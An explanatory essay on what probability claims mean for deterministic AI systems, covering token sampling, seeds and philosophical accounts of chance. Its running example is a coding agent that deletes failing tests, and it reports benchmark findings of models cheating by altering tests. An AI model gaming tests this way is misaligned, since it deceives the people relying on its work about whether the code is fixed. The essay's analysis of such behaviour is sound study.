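# Probabilities for the behaviour of deterministic AI systems

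## What makes an AI system deterministic, and why its probabilities look empty

A system is deterministic if its complete state and inputs fix exactly one output. A pocket calculator is a simple example. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, also do arithmetic on a digital computer, and the same arithmetic gives the same result, even though the same question often gets different answers on different days. Yet developers and safety evaluators routinely describe these models in probabilities, saying for example that a model "misbehaves with probability 0.1%". If the machine can do only one thing in any completely specified situation, it is hard to see what the 0.1% measures.

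### From text to one token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at each step the system adds one of them to the text so far. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, explains a single step with a toy example. A customer-support agent receives the text "refund order please" and has a vocabulary of four tokens, each naming an action.

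The model passes the text through its layers and ends with a short list of numbers that stands for the whole text, here (1.0, 0.5). Training has also given each token in the vocabulary a list of its own. For the token "lookup_order" that list is (2.0, 1.0), and the token's score is the sum of the products, 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. (Some tokens also get a small learned constant.) Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

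p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities at high values and sharpens them at low ones.

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
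| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The system still has to choose one token from the four probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score, which is "lookup_order" every time. People also call this temperature zero. The formula cannot divide by zero, so at that setting the software just takes the maximum and breaks ties by a fixed rule.

The alternative is to draw a token according to the probabilities. At T = 1 the software lays the probabilities end to end on the line from 0 to 1, so that "lookup_order" occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.637, "escalate_case" the stretch from there to 0.839, and so on. It then takes a number u between 0 and 1 and returns the token whose stretch contains u. If u is 0.70, the agent escalates the case. The number u comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that computes a long series of random-looking numbers from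 a starting number, the seed, and always produces the same series from the same seed.

However the token was picked, the software appends it to the text and repeats the procedure, so an early difference carries into every later step. For example, an agent that escalates a case gets a different reply than if it had looked up the order, and everything it writes afterwards is based on a different text.

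### Four arguments, one output

All of this fits into a single function:

y = M(w, x, s, a)

The output is y = M(w, x, s, a), where w is the weights (the numbers learned in training), x is the full input, s is the seed, a is the order of arithmetic, and M is the rest of the program, including the decoding rule and the temperature. The full input includes the user's message, the operator's hidden instructions, the earlier conversation and any retrieved documents. For an agent that acts over several rounds, it also includes whatever its tools will return. The order of arithmetic matters because computers round intermediate results, so (p + q) + r and p + (q + r) can differ in the last digit, and busy servers do not always add in the same order.

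Now give all four arguments definite values and pick any behaviour B that an output either shows or does not show. Then

P(B | w, x, s, a) = 1 if M(w, x, s, a) shows B, and 0 if it does not.

A probability of exactly 0 or 1 is called trivial, and a completely specified run has only trivial probabilities, even with sampling switched on. Hydari and Iqbal argue this by comparing two copies of a model. If the copies have the same weights and the same text, they compute the same scores and therefore the same probabilities for the next token. If their random number generators are also in the same state, they produce the same number u, which selects the same token. Both copies then have the same longer text, and their generators have advanced by the same amount, so the next token also matches, as does every token after it.

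*Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the random number as one more input, which makes sampling a deterministic function of the probabilities and that number. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this idea to work out what a model would have written if the prompt had been different. With the noise values from the original run and a changed prompt, the model can produce only one answer.

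*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) distinguishes two readings of a language model. The literal reading includes the random number generator, so every probability is zero or one once the generator's values are known. The idealized reading, which Beckers prefers, treats each token as a truly random draw from the model's probabilities. If a model gets its seed from the clock, then on the literal reading its most likely answer to a different prompt would depend on the day of the week, which is irrelevant to questions about the model.

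That seems a good reason to leave the seed out of most descriptions. The machine is still deterministic, and Beckers does not say otherwise. Leaving out the seed also does not help with greedy decoding. He shows that the two kinds of description agree there, because even the idealized one puts all the probability on one output.

### Reproducible and predictable are different matters

Determinism is easy to confuse with reproducibility and predictability. A system is reproducible in practice if people can restore its complete state and get the same output again. It is predictable if someone can say what the output will be before it appears.

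Someone who sends the same prompt twice to a commercial model controls part of x, perhaps s, and none of a. If the two answers differ, they can conclude only that some argument changed. Hydari and Iqbal therefore advise reading "temperature zero" to mean only that the decoder no longer samples tokens. A database, a web page or the provider's version of the model may still have changed since the last run.

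Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, reply to people who hold that statistics cannot apply to software because software is deterministic. They call a program "nominally deterministic" if its starting memory and its inputs determine every later state of memory. They list further conditions for a real installation to behave the same way every time, including hardware without intermittent faults, no stored memory such as a database, no clocks, and no race conditions, which are bugs where the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Most of these conditions rule out unnoticed changes to the full input or the stored state. A hardware fault is worse because the machine then fails to compute M.

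A system can be perfectly reproducible and still unpredictable. Pseudo-random number generators are designed to be both, because testers need the same numbers when they rerun a program and users need numbers that nobody can guess. Ladkin and colleagues point out that one could, in principle, work out the next number by following the generator's instructions by hand. In practice, that takes far longer than running the generator, and for some generators it would take more computing than anyone has.

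Their other example is a program with a one-line loop. It starts with x = 0.534, replaces x with λ(1 − x²) − 1 a very large number of times, then prints 1 if x is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. (This x is not the input of M.) With λ = 2 the step becomes x ← 1 − 2x², and the first six values are 0.534, 0.430, 0.631, 0.204, 0.916 and −0.680, with no pattern that would let a reader predict the millionth value.

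The reason is visible if one writes x as the sine of an angle φ. Since 1 − 2 sin²φ = sin(90° − 2φ), every pass doubles the angle, and with it any error in the angle. An error in the sixteenth decimal place fills the whole range after about fifty passes. (The values of λ between 3 and 4 that Ladkin and colleagues mention belong to a related formula, the logistic map. Above λ = 2 this loop runs off to minus infinity from almost every start.)

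Computer arithmetic rounds at about that decimal place, so the printed digit may not be mathematically correct. The program is still deterministic, because it prints the same digit every time it runs with the same arithmetic. The only practical way to learn that digit is to run the program.

A system can also be predictable without being deterministic. A device that drew its tokens from physical noise, with 99.99% of the probability on one of them, would be easy to predict but not deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* quotes Laplace's description of an intelligence so well informed that "nothing would be uncertain" to it, and adds that for finite observers inside the world, determinism and predictability have no logical connection. Laplace's intelligence would know every output of M in advance, but an evaluator with a new prompt and a large model does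 not.

### The coding agent

Suppose a company runs a coding agent with greedy decoding, on hardware that always adds numbers in the same order, so the agent always produces the same output for a given task file. Each task file contains some code, a description of what the code should do, and a set of tests that check whether it does, one of which is failing. The agent is supposed to repair the code, but deleting the test would also make the failure disappear. There are 1,000,000 possible task files, and the agent deletes the failing test on 200 of them.

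Real coding agents do behave this way, though the numbers above are invented. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by altering the test or writing code that recognised it. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks, built from real software repairs, and on 2.9% of another, built from short programming puzzles. On a further set of puzzles, stricter instructions cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

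Those models date from 2025, but newer models still try to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a finding from early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. Cheating seems much rarer in everyday work. Among 472 fixes in which coding agents changed test files, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) counts 3 that removed tests, and those tests were not necessarily failing.

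So what might somebody mean by "the probability that the agent deletes a test"? There are at least four candidates.

- A share of inputs. Hold the weights and the arithmetic constant and let the task file vary. The agent deletes a test on 200 files in 1,000,000, though if users send some files more often than others, the share of actual runs will be a different number. Ladkin and colleagues describe software failure this way: a function assigns 1 to each input the program handles correctly and 0 to each one it does not, inputs arrive with certain frequencies, and one asks for the proportion of zeros.
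- A share of seeds. Hold the task file constant and let the seed vary. Under greedy decoding the seed does nothing, so for every file this share is 0 or 1. With sampling switched on it could be anything in between, just as 20.2% of the values of u in the support example lead to "escalate_case". The seed really is a separate argument: *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) describes running different models on the same noise values, which varies w and leaves the noise alone.
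- A share of training runs. The weights came out of a process that itself uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights and to switch off parts of the network at random during training. Another training seed would have produced another w, perhaps with other bad files or none. A developer who wonders whether a training method tends to produce test-deleting agents is asking about this share, which is expensive to measure.
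- Someone's credence. An engineer has a new task file on her desk and has not run it yet. Nothing about the machine varies here. The number describes how strongly she expects the agent to delete the test.

### Frequency, credence and chance

Shares of files, seeds and training runs are all frequencies. A frequency is the proportion of cases in some set, the reference class, in which a thing happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the simplest frequentist view says that probability is just this proportion, counted over cases that actually occur. The view has a well-known problem with single cases. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Likewise, any behaviour has a frequency of either 0 or 1 in one run of the coding agent on one file. A share of possible files also departs from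 the strict view, because most of the million files may never reach the agent.

A credence is a person's degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Frank Ramsey defined it precisely in 1926 in terms of betting. Roughly, a person's credence in an event is 0.3 if she thinks 30 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays one pound if the event happens. If her prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can sell her a set of bets that loses her money whatever happens. Ladkin and colleagues illustrate credence with a jar of Smarties. The number of orange ones is fixed, but people guessing from outside can sensibly offer odds on it. Their odds can differ without anyone being mistaken, because they know different things. An engineer who has heard only "200 in a million" might put her credence in a deletion at 0.0002, while a colleague who ran the same file this morning and saw the test deleted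 puts his close to 1.

A chance is a probability held to be a feature of the world and not of anyone's knowledge. The usual example is a radium atom, whose probability of decaying within a year is about 0.0004 whether or not anyone knows it. Karl Popper explained such probabilities as propensities, which are tendencies of a whole experimental set-up to produce certain results. Philosophers dispute whether a deterministic system can have chances other than 0 and 1.

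The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists non-triviality among its requirements for any account of probability, meaning that values between 0 and 1 must at least be possible. Its example of failure is a rule that gives 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. This rule obeys all the axioms of probability, but hardly anyone would call it an account of probability. The function M gives the same values once its four arguments are definite.

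The claim that the coding agent deletes the test with probability 0.02% is therefore false if it is about one completely specified run, because the right number is 0 or 1. It may well be true if it is about a million files, other seeds, training runs that never took place, or the speaker's own expectations, but then it is no longer about the run that is about to start. The speaker then needs to say which of these the number describes and why it should matter to someone deciding whether to let the agent open the next file.

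## Can a deterministic system have chances other than 0 and 1?

The one remaining way to defend "0.02%" as a claim about the upcoming run is to treat it as a chance, a feature of the world itself. Most people think a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and few would change their minds on learning that its motion follows Newton's deterministic laws. If the coin can have a 50% chance of landing heads, perhaps the coding agent has a 0.02% chance of deleting the test in the next file.

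Karl Popper and David Lewis held quite different views about the nature of chance, but they agreed that a deterministic system cannot have chances other than 0 and 1. Lewis said that reconciling chance with determinism "can't be done". Loewer noted in *Determinism and Chance* (2001) that neither of them gave much of a reason, though Schaffer later gave several in *Deterministic Chance?* (2007).

### The argument against

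Let H be the complete history of the world up to a time t, and let L be the laws of nature. In a deterministic world, for any event A, H and L together either entail that A happens or entail that it does not. In the smaller case of the coding agent, the weights, the rest of the program, the arithmetic and the task file take the place of H and L.

The next premise connects chance with belief. Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Objective Chance*, called it the Principal Principle:

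C(A | X & E) = x

Here C gives the credences of a reasonable person who has no evidence yet, and the bar means "given". X is the proposition that A has chance x at time t. E is any further evidence compatible with X and admissible at t. So a person who learns that a coin has a 50% chance of heads, and learns nothing inadmissible, should have a credence of 0.5 in heads.

Without the word "admissible", the principle would be wrong, because someone who has already seen how the coin landed should base her credence on what she saw rather than on the 50% chance. Lewis only sketched what the word covers. Roughly, evidence is admissible if it changes a person's credence in an outcome only by changing her credence about the chance of that outcome. He thought that facts about history up to t are generally admissible, and so are the laws of nature.

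One of Lewis's examples is a coin with a displaced centre of mass. It has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses, and thousands of tosses of duplicate coins have given about 90% heads. If you remain certain, despite all this evidence, that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, your credence in heads should also stay at 50%. Lewis called this kind of uncertainty "resilient", meaning that new evidence does not get rid of it.

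Lyon (2010), in *Deterministic probability*, sets out how these premises collide:

1. Suppose that the world is deterministic, that A happens, and that A had a chance of 0.0002.
2. H and L are admissible, so they can stand in for E. The Principal Principle then gives C(A | X & H & L) = 0.0002.
3. H and L entail A, so the rules of probability give C(A | X & H & L) = 1.

The same credence cannot be both 0.0002 and 1. If A does not happen, step 3 gives a credence of 0, which is also inconsistent with 0.0002. Only a chance of exactly 0 or 1 avoids the contradiction.

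This argument is part of Schaffer's broader case against deterministic chance. Many functions obey the axioms of probability, and he thinks the chance function is the one that plays the role of chance. That role consists of connections to credence, possibility, time, intrinsicness, lawhood and causation. Chance is connected to time because only the future seems chancy, and to intrinsicness because exact duplicates of a set-up should have the same chances. It is connected to causation because a chance can help explain how a cause led to its effect only if it concerns something that happens between them. Schaffer thinks deterministic chance is compatible with these three connections but breaks the ones to credence, possibility and lawhood.

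The conflict described above is how deterministic chances fail Schaffer's requirement on credence. His requirement on possibility says that if A has a chance above zero at time t, A happens in some possible world with the same laws and the same history up to t. In a deterministic world, the laws and history allow only one continuation, so an event that doesn't happen can't have a chance above zero. If the agent keeps the test in a certain file, no possible world has the same program and the same file but a deleted test.

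Under the lawhood principle, history and the laws together must entail what the chances are. Given the history, deterministic laws entail either that A happens or that it does not, so Schaffer concludes that they can supply only chances of 1 or 0.

### Chances at more than one level

Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, rejects step 2. His example is a cross between two pea plants, each with one dominant and one recessive variant of the gene for pea shape and of the gene for pea colour. Round is dominant over wrinkled, and yellow over green. By Mendel's laws, an offspring has a chance of 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875 of having round, green peas. If the plants grow in a Newtonian world, the laws of particle motion, together with the exact state of every particle, give the same outcome a chance of 0 or 1.

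Glynn accepts both numbers. Everyone already agrees that chance depends on time, so rain on Sunday can have a 30% chance on Monday and a 90% chance on Saturday without contradiction. He says chance also depends on the level of description. The chance of an event at a given level is whatever the laws of that level, combined with history, entail.

Each of Schaffer's three principles is then restricted to a single level. Mendel's laws and the history of the plants entail 0.1875, so the number is lawful. They are also compatible with both round, green peas and other peas, so both outcomes are possible at that level. For the principle about credence, L includes the laws of particle motion, which carry information about the peas that does not come through the Mendelian chance. H and L together are therefore inadmissible relative to that chance, and step 2 fails.

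Glynn argues against Schaffer's unrestricted principle about possibility with a variation on the example. Suppose the particle laws are very slightly indeterministic, so that a plant on course to produce round, green peas has a tiny chance of producing another kind. The unrestricted principle then allows the Mendelian chance of 0.8125 for another kind. But if the particle laws are fully deterministic, the principle requires that chance to be 0, although nothing about the breeding has changed. This seems a good reason to prefer the restricted version.

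He also has an argument from causation, which he treats as secondary. Many people think that causes tend to raise the chance of their effects, meaning that the chance of the effect given the cause is higher than its chance given no cause. Calculating a probability "given" something means dividing by the probability of that thing. If all chances are 0 or 1, then either the cause or its absence has chance 0, so one of the two calculations divides by zero, and no cause ever raises a chance. Stricter instructions sharply cut GPT-5's cheating in ImpossibleBench. It is natural to think they lowered the chance of cheating on each puzzle, but on Schaffer's view they lowered only the frequency of cheating.

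Glynn concedes that a person who knows all the laws, including those of the particles, should plausibly follow the trivial chance, and that his restricted version of the Principal Principle does not imply this. This is a minor problem in the case of peas, because nobody knows the state of every particle in a plant.

Lyon has a more damaging objection to this kind of reply. Statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat by the motion of particles, assigns probabilities to the exact state an ice cube is in right now. The complete history up to now includes that state, so history alone determines which state it is, and step 2 works with H in place of H and L. To answer this objection, a defender of such chances has to call historical facts inadmissible, but Glynn counts them as admissible. Calling them inadmissible would also mean giving up Lewis's idea that uncertainty about chancy events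 remains however much we know about the past.

A further problem for the coding agent is finding a law. Mendel's laws apply to plants that nobody has crossed yet, and he confirmed them on thousands of plants. "200 in 1,000,000" is a count over one finite collection of files for one set of weights. A law might relate how developers train an agent to how often it deletes tests on a certain kind of task. But GPT-5's cheating rate in ImpossibleBench varied widely between sets of tasks, which does not look much like Mendel's steady ratios.

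### Ignorance and explanation

Subjectivists accept Schaffer's conclusion and say that every probability between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world is a credence. Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* shows the appeal of this view with a machine, built by Persi Diaconis and colleagues, that tosses coins so precisely that a coin placed heads up lands heads up. It is hard to believe that this coin has a 50% chance of landing tails. Yet a coin tossed by hand could start with exactly the same speed and spin. The only difference would then be that people know how the machine's coin will land.

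Gallow does not think ignorance can fully explain chances other than 0 and 1 in a deterministic system. A casino that used a loaded die could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody knew it was loaded. Whether a die is fair seems to depend on how its mass is distributed, whatever anyone believes.

Loewer makes a similar point about ice. Newton's laws allow exact states in which a block of ice in warm water grows and the water gets warmer. Physicists explain why nobody sees this by saying such states are overwhelmingly improbable. If "improbable" only describes someone's ignorance, it is hard to see how it could explain why the ice doesn't grow.

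Schaffer replies, in a passage that Lyon quotes, that the exact motions of the particles explain the melting, not the probability, which is just "the measure of our ignorance of the real micro-explanation". The probability works like the "probably" in "an asteroid probably killed the dinosaurs", which expresses doubt about which explanation is right.

Lyon thinks the comparison fails. People who say this about the dinosaurs give no probability to their being alive today, because everyone knows they are not. But the standard explanation of melting gives some probability to the ice staying frozen, even though the person explaining it has seen the puddle. So the probability in the explanation does not reflect anyone's present ignorance. It might reflect what people should have believed before the ice melted, as Schaffer suggested to Lyon, but then it is no longer like the dinosaur case.

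Lyon concludes that the probabilities of statistical mechanics are neither chances nor credences. He calls them counterfactual probabilities, and explains them with a square peg that will not go through a round hole. Tracing every particle in the peg and the board could explain this, but it would leave out the important fact that the peg would also have failed to go through if its particles had been arranged differently. Sometimes this robustness is a matter of degree, and a probability can express it, as when ice melts from almost every exact state it could have been in.

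We can ask the same question about the coding agent. Suppose it deletes the test in some file. An engineer could make 1,000 variants of the file by renaming variables and rewording the description, then count how many lead to a deletion. If 990 do, something about the task brings out the behaviour, but if none do, the deletion was a fluke of the exact wording. Either way, she already knew that the agent deleted the original test, and she has now learned a further fact about the agent that doesn't depend on her credence.

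The weak point is how to weigh the variants. A thousand renamings could give a very different share from a thousand rewordings, and neither set is obviously the right one. Lyon suggests weighing possibilities by their similarity to the actual case, an idea from the philosopher John Bigelow, but he only sketches it. He also admits that the dispute over the word "chance" is partly about terminology. Gallow says much the same about his own disagreement with people who prefer "epistemic probability".

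### Weighing the possible starting states

Counterfactual probabilities need a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each set of possible states. Loewer finds one in Lewis's own theory of laws, although Lewis himself rejected chances between 0 and 1 in deterministic systems. According to that theory, the laws of nature are the regularities in the best summary of what happens in the world, meaning the one that best balances simplicity and information. The chances are the probabilities that appear in that summary. For example, a list of every result in a long series of coin tosses is informative but very long, while "independent tosses with probability 1/2" is short and fits the series better than any other description that short.

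Lewis assumed that these probabilities always concern how one state of the world leads to the next. Loewer drops this assumption and allows the summary to include a probability distribution over the initial state of the universe. His summary, whose details come from the physicist and philosopher David Albert, consists of Newton's laws, a statement that the universe began in a state of low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one), and a uniform distribution over the exact states that fit this description.

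These three assumptions can explain why ice melts in warm water and why gases spread out. Newton's laws alone can't, since they work equally well backwards in time. If these assumptions together are the best summary, their probabilities are chances. These chances don't conflict with deterministic laws, because they apply to the world's starting state and not to how it changes afterwards.

In *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, Briggs also argues that Lewis's core views have room for such chances. Briggs rejects the easier reply that the world is indeterministic at the quantum level and that this indeterminism carries over to coins and dice. That reply would not help with the coding agent anyway, because engineers design computer chips so that quantum effects almost never change a result. The chance of a deletion on a given file would still be very close to 0 or 1.

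Schaffer offers a rival summary, which combines the deterministic laws with the exact starting state of the universe instead of a distribution over starting states. This summary entails every event in history, so it is far more informative. It is unclear whether it is also too complicated. Glynn quotes Carl Hoefer's question of whether the exact state makes the summary infinitely more complex or adds just one proposition, which Lewis's theory does not settle. Glynn replies that the rival summary still omits useful information about what tends to happen in certain kinds of situation, such as a cross between two pea plants. Loewer admits that some people will doubt whether a distribution over starting states can be a law.

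Ismael, in *Probability in Deterministic Physics*, argues for a measure without relying on any theory of laws. Deterministic laws fix what follows from each exact state of the universe, but scientists never know the exact state. What they know is always compatible with many states that lead to different outcomes, and the laws do not determine how to divide one's expectations among them. For example, a freak air current could wreck an experiment without breaking any law, and physicists ignore this possibility only because they consider it improbable.

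Testing a deterministic theory raises the same problem, because almost any evidence is compatible with the theory if the starting state was unusual enough. Scientists therefore have to ask how unusual it would need to be.

Treating all the possibilities as equally likely does not solve this. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and therefore faces of up to 4 cm². If all lengths are equally likely, the probability of a side under 1 cm is 1/2. If all areas are equally likely, the probability of a face under 1 cm² is 1/4. But a cube has a side under 1 cm exactly when it has a face under 1 cm². Which answer is right, if either, depends on what the factory produces. Ismael concludes that the measure is an empirical part of a theory, as objective as its laws. Her basic quantity is the probability that a system picked at random from those of kind B is also of kind A.

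The obvious objection is that "random pick" already contains the idea of probability, so this does not explain what probability is. Ismael deliberately sets that question aside. She also accepts that nobody who knew the state completely would need the measure. She shows that limited observers need something beyond the laws, but this does not show that one particular run has a chance of 0.02%.

Hoefer (2016), in *Objective chance*, finds chance easier to understand in a deterministic world than in an indeterministic one. If someone says that a set-up has a basic, unexplained chance of 0.4 of producing some result, it is hard to say what would be different about the world if the chance were 0.55. The claim cannot be that 40% of actual trials have this result, since frequencies can differ from chances. Nor can it be that about 40% would have it in a long series, because that is only very likely,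 and "very likely" is another claim about chance. If the claim is that a person's credence should be 0.4, something about the set-up has to explain why.

Maudlin doesn't see this difficulty. In *Three Roads to Objective Probability*, he suggests that we need nothing more from basic chances than what physicists already have. They know how to use and test claims about them, and have measured the half-life of tritium at about 4,499 days.

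Hoefer's preferred model is a tossed coin, whose upward speed and rate of spin decide how it lands. On a graph of these two quantities, the combinations that give heads and those that give tails form thin alternating bands of about equal area. People cannot control their tosses finely enough to aim for a band, so their tosses scatter over many bands and about half the tosses give heads. (There is a bias of around 1% towards the side that starts facing up.) The exact pattern of the scatter hardly matters, which mathematicians use in the method of arbitrary functions. The 50% here has a clear meaning, and it depends on deterministic physics and on how people's tosses vary.

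A critic can ask why the starting conditions are scattered in just the right way, and whether basic chances are needed to explain that. Hoefer says he has no definitive answer, but he points out that every explanation stops somewhere and that starting conditions are a reasonable place to stop.

### Copying and rerunning

Software can return to exactly the same state, unlike a gas or a hand-tossed coin, which never does so while someone is watching. Anyone who has the coding agent's weights, program and hardware settings can copy the next task file into a closed test environment and run the agent there to see what it does. Suppose an engineer does this at nine in the morning, sees the agent delete the test, and has scheduled the real run for noon. She should now be almost certain that the agent will delete the test at noon, doubting only whether the copy was exact and the hardware is working.

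In Lewis's coin example, a person who is sure that the chance of heads is 50% keeps a credence of 50% even after hearing about 86 heads in 100 tosses. The engineer's credence, by contrast, goes from 0.0002 to nearly 1 after a single run, and that run is a historical fact of the kind that Lewis considered admissible. She needed to know only that the agent is deterministic and that she had copied everything that matters, not the state of every particle or even how the agent works.

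This evidence is often available, but not always. Customers of a commercial model control too little of its state to copy it, and a file that a user will write next week does not exist yet.

Copying weakens Glynn's reply the most. In his example the determinism is in the particles, far below the level at which breeders describe their plants, but the coding agent is deterministic at the level of programs and files, where engineers describe it. "The same program with the same input gives the same output" is about as good a law as there is at that level. Together with what happened at nine, this law entails a deletion at noon, so by Glynn's own definition the chance of a deletion at that level is 1.

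Glynn could move to a coarser level, where the description mentions only "a repair task with a failing test" and not what is in the file. There might be a chance of 0.0002 at that level without contradiction. But the engineer has no reason to rely on that chance. Glynn's concession about people who know everything mattered little for peas, whereas here it applies to anyone who can run the system on a spare machine.

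Loewer's account handles the noon run well enough, because he expects people to update the original distribution on whatever they observe, and after the run at nine this gives a probability close to 1. Schaffer's rival summary is the problem for him. Nobody will ever write down the exact starting state of the universe, but the exact description of the agent is stored on a disk. The example allows an even shorter description, a list of the 200 bad files. Twenty bits are enough to number a million files, so the list takes 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. "0.02%" is simpler than the list, but the list gives the right answer for every file, so it is far from clear that the percentage is the better summary.

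Hoefer's account gives a probability between 0 and 1 only if something still varies. It gives none once the engineer has fixed the file and the agent uses greedy decoding. The account still works when the files themselves vary, or when the agent samples its tokens with a seed that nobody has recorded. However, the bands for heads and tails in a coin toss are thin and evenly spread, while the 200 bad files might all come from one company's projects. The frequency of deletions would then depend heavily on how much work that company sends.

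Ismael's argument is unaffected, since she already accepts that someone with complete knowledge would not need a probability measure. Running the agent on one file shows what it does with that file, but not what it does with the other 999,999. Even an engineer who ran it on all of them would not know how often users will send each one.

Lyon's proposal is slightly stronger here than before. He never claimed that counterfactual probabilities survive new evidence, and he cares mostly about explaining what has already happened. Software also makes these probabilities much easier to study, because an engineer can change one line of a file and run the agent again with everything else exactly the same, which a physicist can't do with an ice cube.

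The subjectivist has the most natural account of the engineer's morning, since only her knowledge changed at nine o'clock. But the subjectivist still faces the problem of the loaded die. The agent would delete the test on 200 of the million files even if nobody had ever run it on them. A colleague who thinks the number is 20 is mistaken, and the engineer can prove it to him by running the agent on the files.

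## How a coarser description produces probabilities

The coding agent's 0.02% probability no longer applies once the engineer names a particular file, but it applies again if she describes the file less exactly, as "a repair task with a failing test". Coarse-graining means describing a system in less detail, so that many exact states count as the same state. In *Emergent Chance*, List and Pivato (2015) analyse how this affects determinism and argue that the probabilities at the coarser level can be real chances.

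### Exact histories and branching histories

Their model starts with a set of exact states. A history gives the system's state at each time, and the laws permit some histories and forbid others. A history is deterministic if, at every time, the laws permit only one continuation of the history up to then. If they permit two or more continuations at some time, the history branches.

List and Pivato then add a smaller set of coarse states and a function σ that assigns one coarse state to each exact state. Many exact states may share a coarse state, but the coarse state cannot change unless the exact state does. Applying σ at each moment turns an exact history into a coarse one.

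In the first example, the exact state is a real number, and σ rounds it to the nearest integer. Five deterministic histories start close together and slowly drift apart. After rounding, all five are identical for the first nine time steps and then separate. Someone who has only the rounded record at step nine therefore sees several possible continuations, although each exact history has just one.

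The same applies to the coding agent. Let the exact state include the program, the weights and the contents of the task file, and let σ keep only "repair task waiting", "test kept" or "test deleted". Each exact history has one continuation, but the coarse state "repair task waiting" can lead to either result, because 999,800 files lead to one and 200 to the other.

Glynn also made chance relative to a level of description, but List and Pivato change which events have probabilities. A coarse probability function covers only coarse events and depends only on the coarse history. "The coarse chance of a deletion, given this exact file" therefore has no value, not even 0 or 1, because the exact file is not an event at that level. List and Pivato think that earlier arguments against deterministic chance mixed levels in this way. They say that nothing prevents branching histories at the coarse level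 from meeting Schaffer's requirements.

List and Pivato propose a test, applied separately at each level of description, to answer the objection that coarse probabilities only measure an observer's ignorance. If a person's probability for an event becomes 0 or 1 once they have complete information about the history so far, described at that level, the probability was purely epistemic, meaning that it came from ignorance alone.

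Suppose a gambler has thrown two dice behind a screen. The coarse history already includes the result, so an onlooker's probability of 1/36 for a pair of ones reflects only ignorance. But before the next throw, the probability is 1/36 even given the complete coarse history. List and Pivato say that a critic who attributes both probabilities to ignorance can't distinguish these cases.

Both cases also arise for the engineer. If the agent worked overnight and nobody has read the log, her credence of 0.0002 that it deleted the last test reflects pure ignorance by this standard, but the same credence about the next, unopened task does not.

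A critic could still say that both probabilities reflect missing information, of a kind that the log would supply for the first question and only the contents of the file would supply for the second. The test does not rule out this view, but it does show that the second probability would remain even with perfect records at the level where the engineer works.

Conversely, List and Pivato prove that any branching system can be a coarse view of some deterministic one. They add a "book" that contains the whole history and a "clock" that marks the current place in it. A language model that draws its tokens with a stored list of random numbers comes close to this, with the list as the book and the position in the list as the clock. List and Pivato conclude that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is deterministic without naming a level.

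### A worked example

Branching shows which continuations are possible, but not how probable each one is. List and Pivato acknowledge in a footnote that many probability assignments fit the same coarse histories. They prefer the most symmetric one, but their argument does not require a unique assignment. A definite probability requires adding a measure over the exact states.

A simple system shows what the measure contributes. Its state is a number x between 0 and 1, and each step doubles x and drops any whole-number part. In symbols, this is x → 2x mod 1. (List and Pivato use a close relative, the tent map.) An observer sees only whether x is in the left half, below 1/2, or the right half.

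Starting from 0.30, the values are 0.30, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.40, and the observer sees left, right, left, left. Starting from 0.32, they are 0.32, 0.64, 0.28 and 0.56, which gives left, right, left, right. The observer cannot tell the two starting points apart until the fourth observation.

The observations are the binary digits of the starting number, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and each doubling moves on to the next digit. Every finite series of lefts and rights comes from some starting number, so past observations never rule out either result for the next one.

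Now suppose the starting number has density 2x, so large numbers are more likely than small ones. The probability that it lies between a and b is then b² − a².

- The first observation is "left" if x is below 1/2, which has probability 1/4 = 0.25.
- The second is "left" if x is between 0 and 1/4 or between 1/2 and 3/4. The probability is 1/16 + 5/16 = 0.375.
- The third is "left" on four intervals, each 1/8 wide. Their probabilities add up to (1 + 5 + 9 + 13)/64 = 0.4375.

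At the nth observation the probability is 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which tends to 1/2. Other starting densities approach the same value:

| Starting density | 1st observation | 2nd | 3rd | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.4995 |
| 1 (uniform) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 − 2x | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.5005 |

This happens because each doubling stretches the two halves of the density to full width and averages them. For example, the density 2x becomes x + 1/2 after one doubling and x/2 + 3/4 after two, with the slope halving each time. More generally, if the starting density differs between any two points by at most K times the distance between them, the probability of "left" at the nth observation is within K/2ⁿ⁺² of 1/2.

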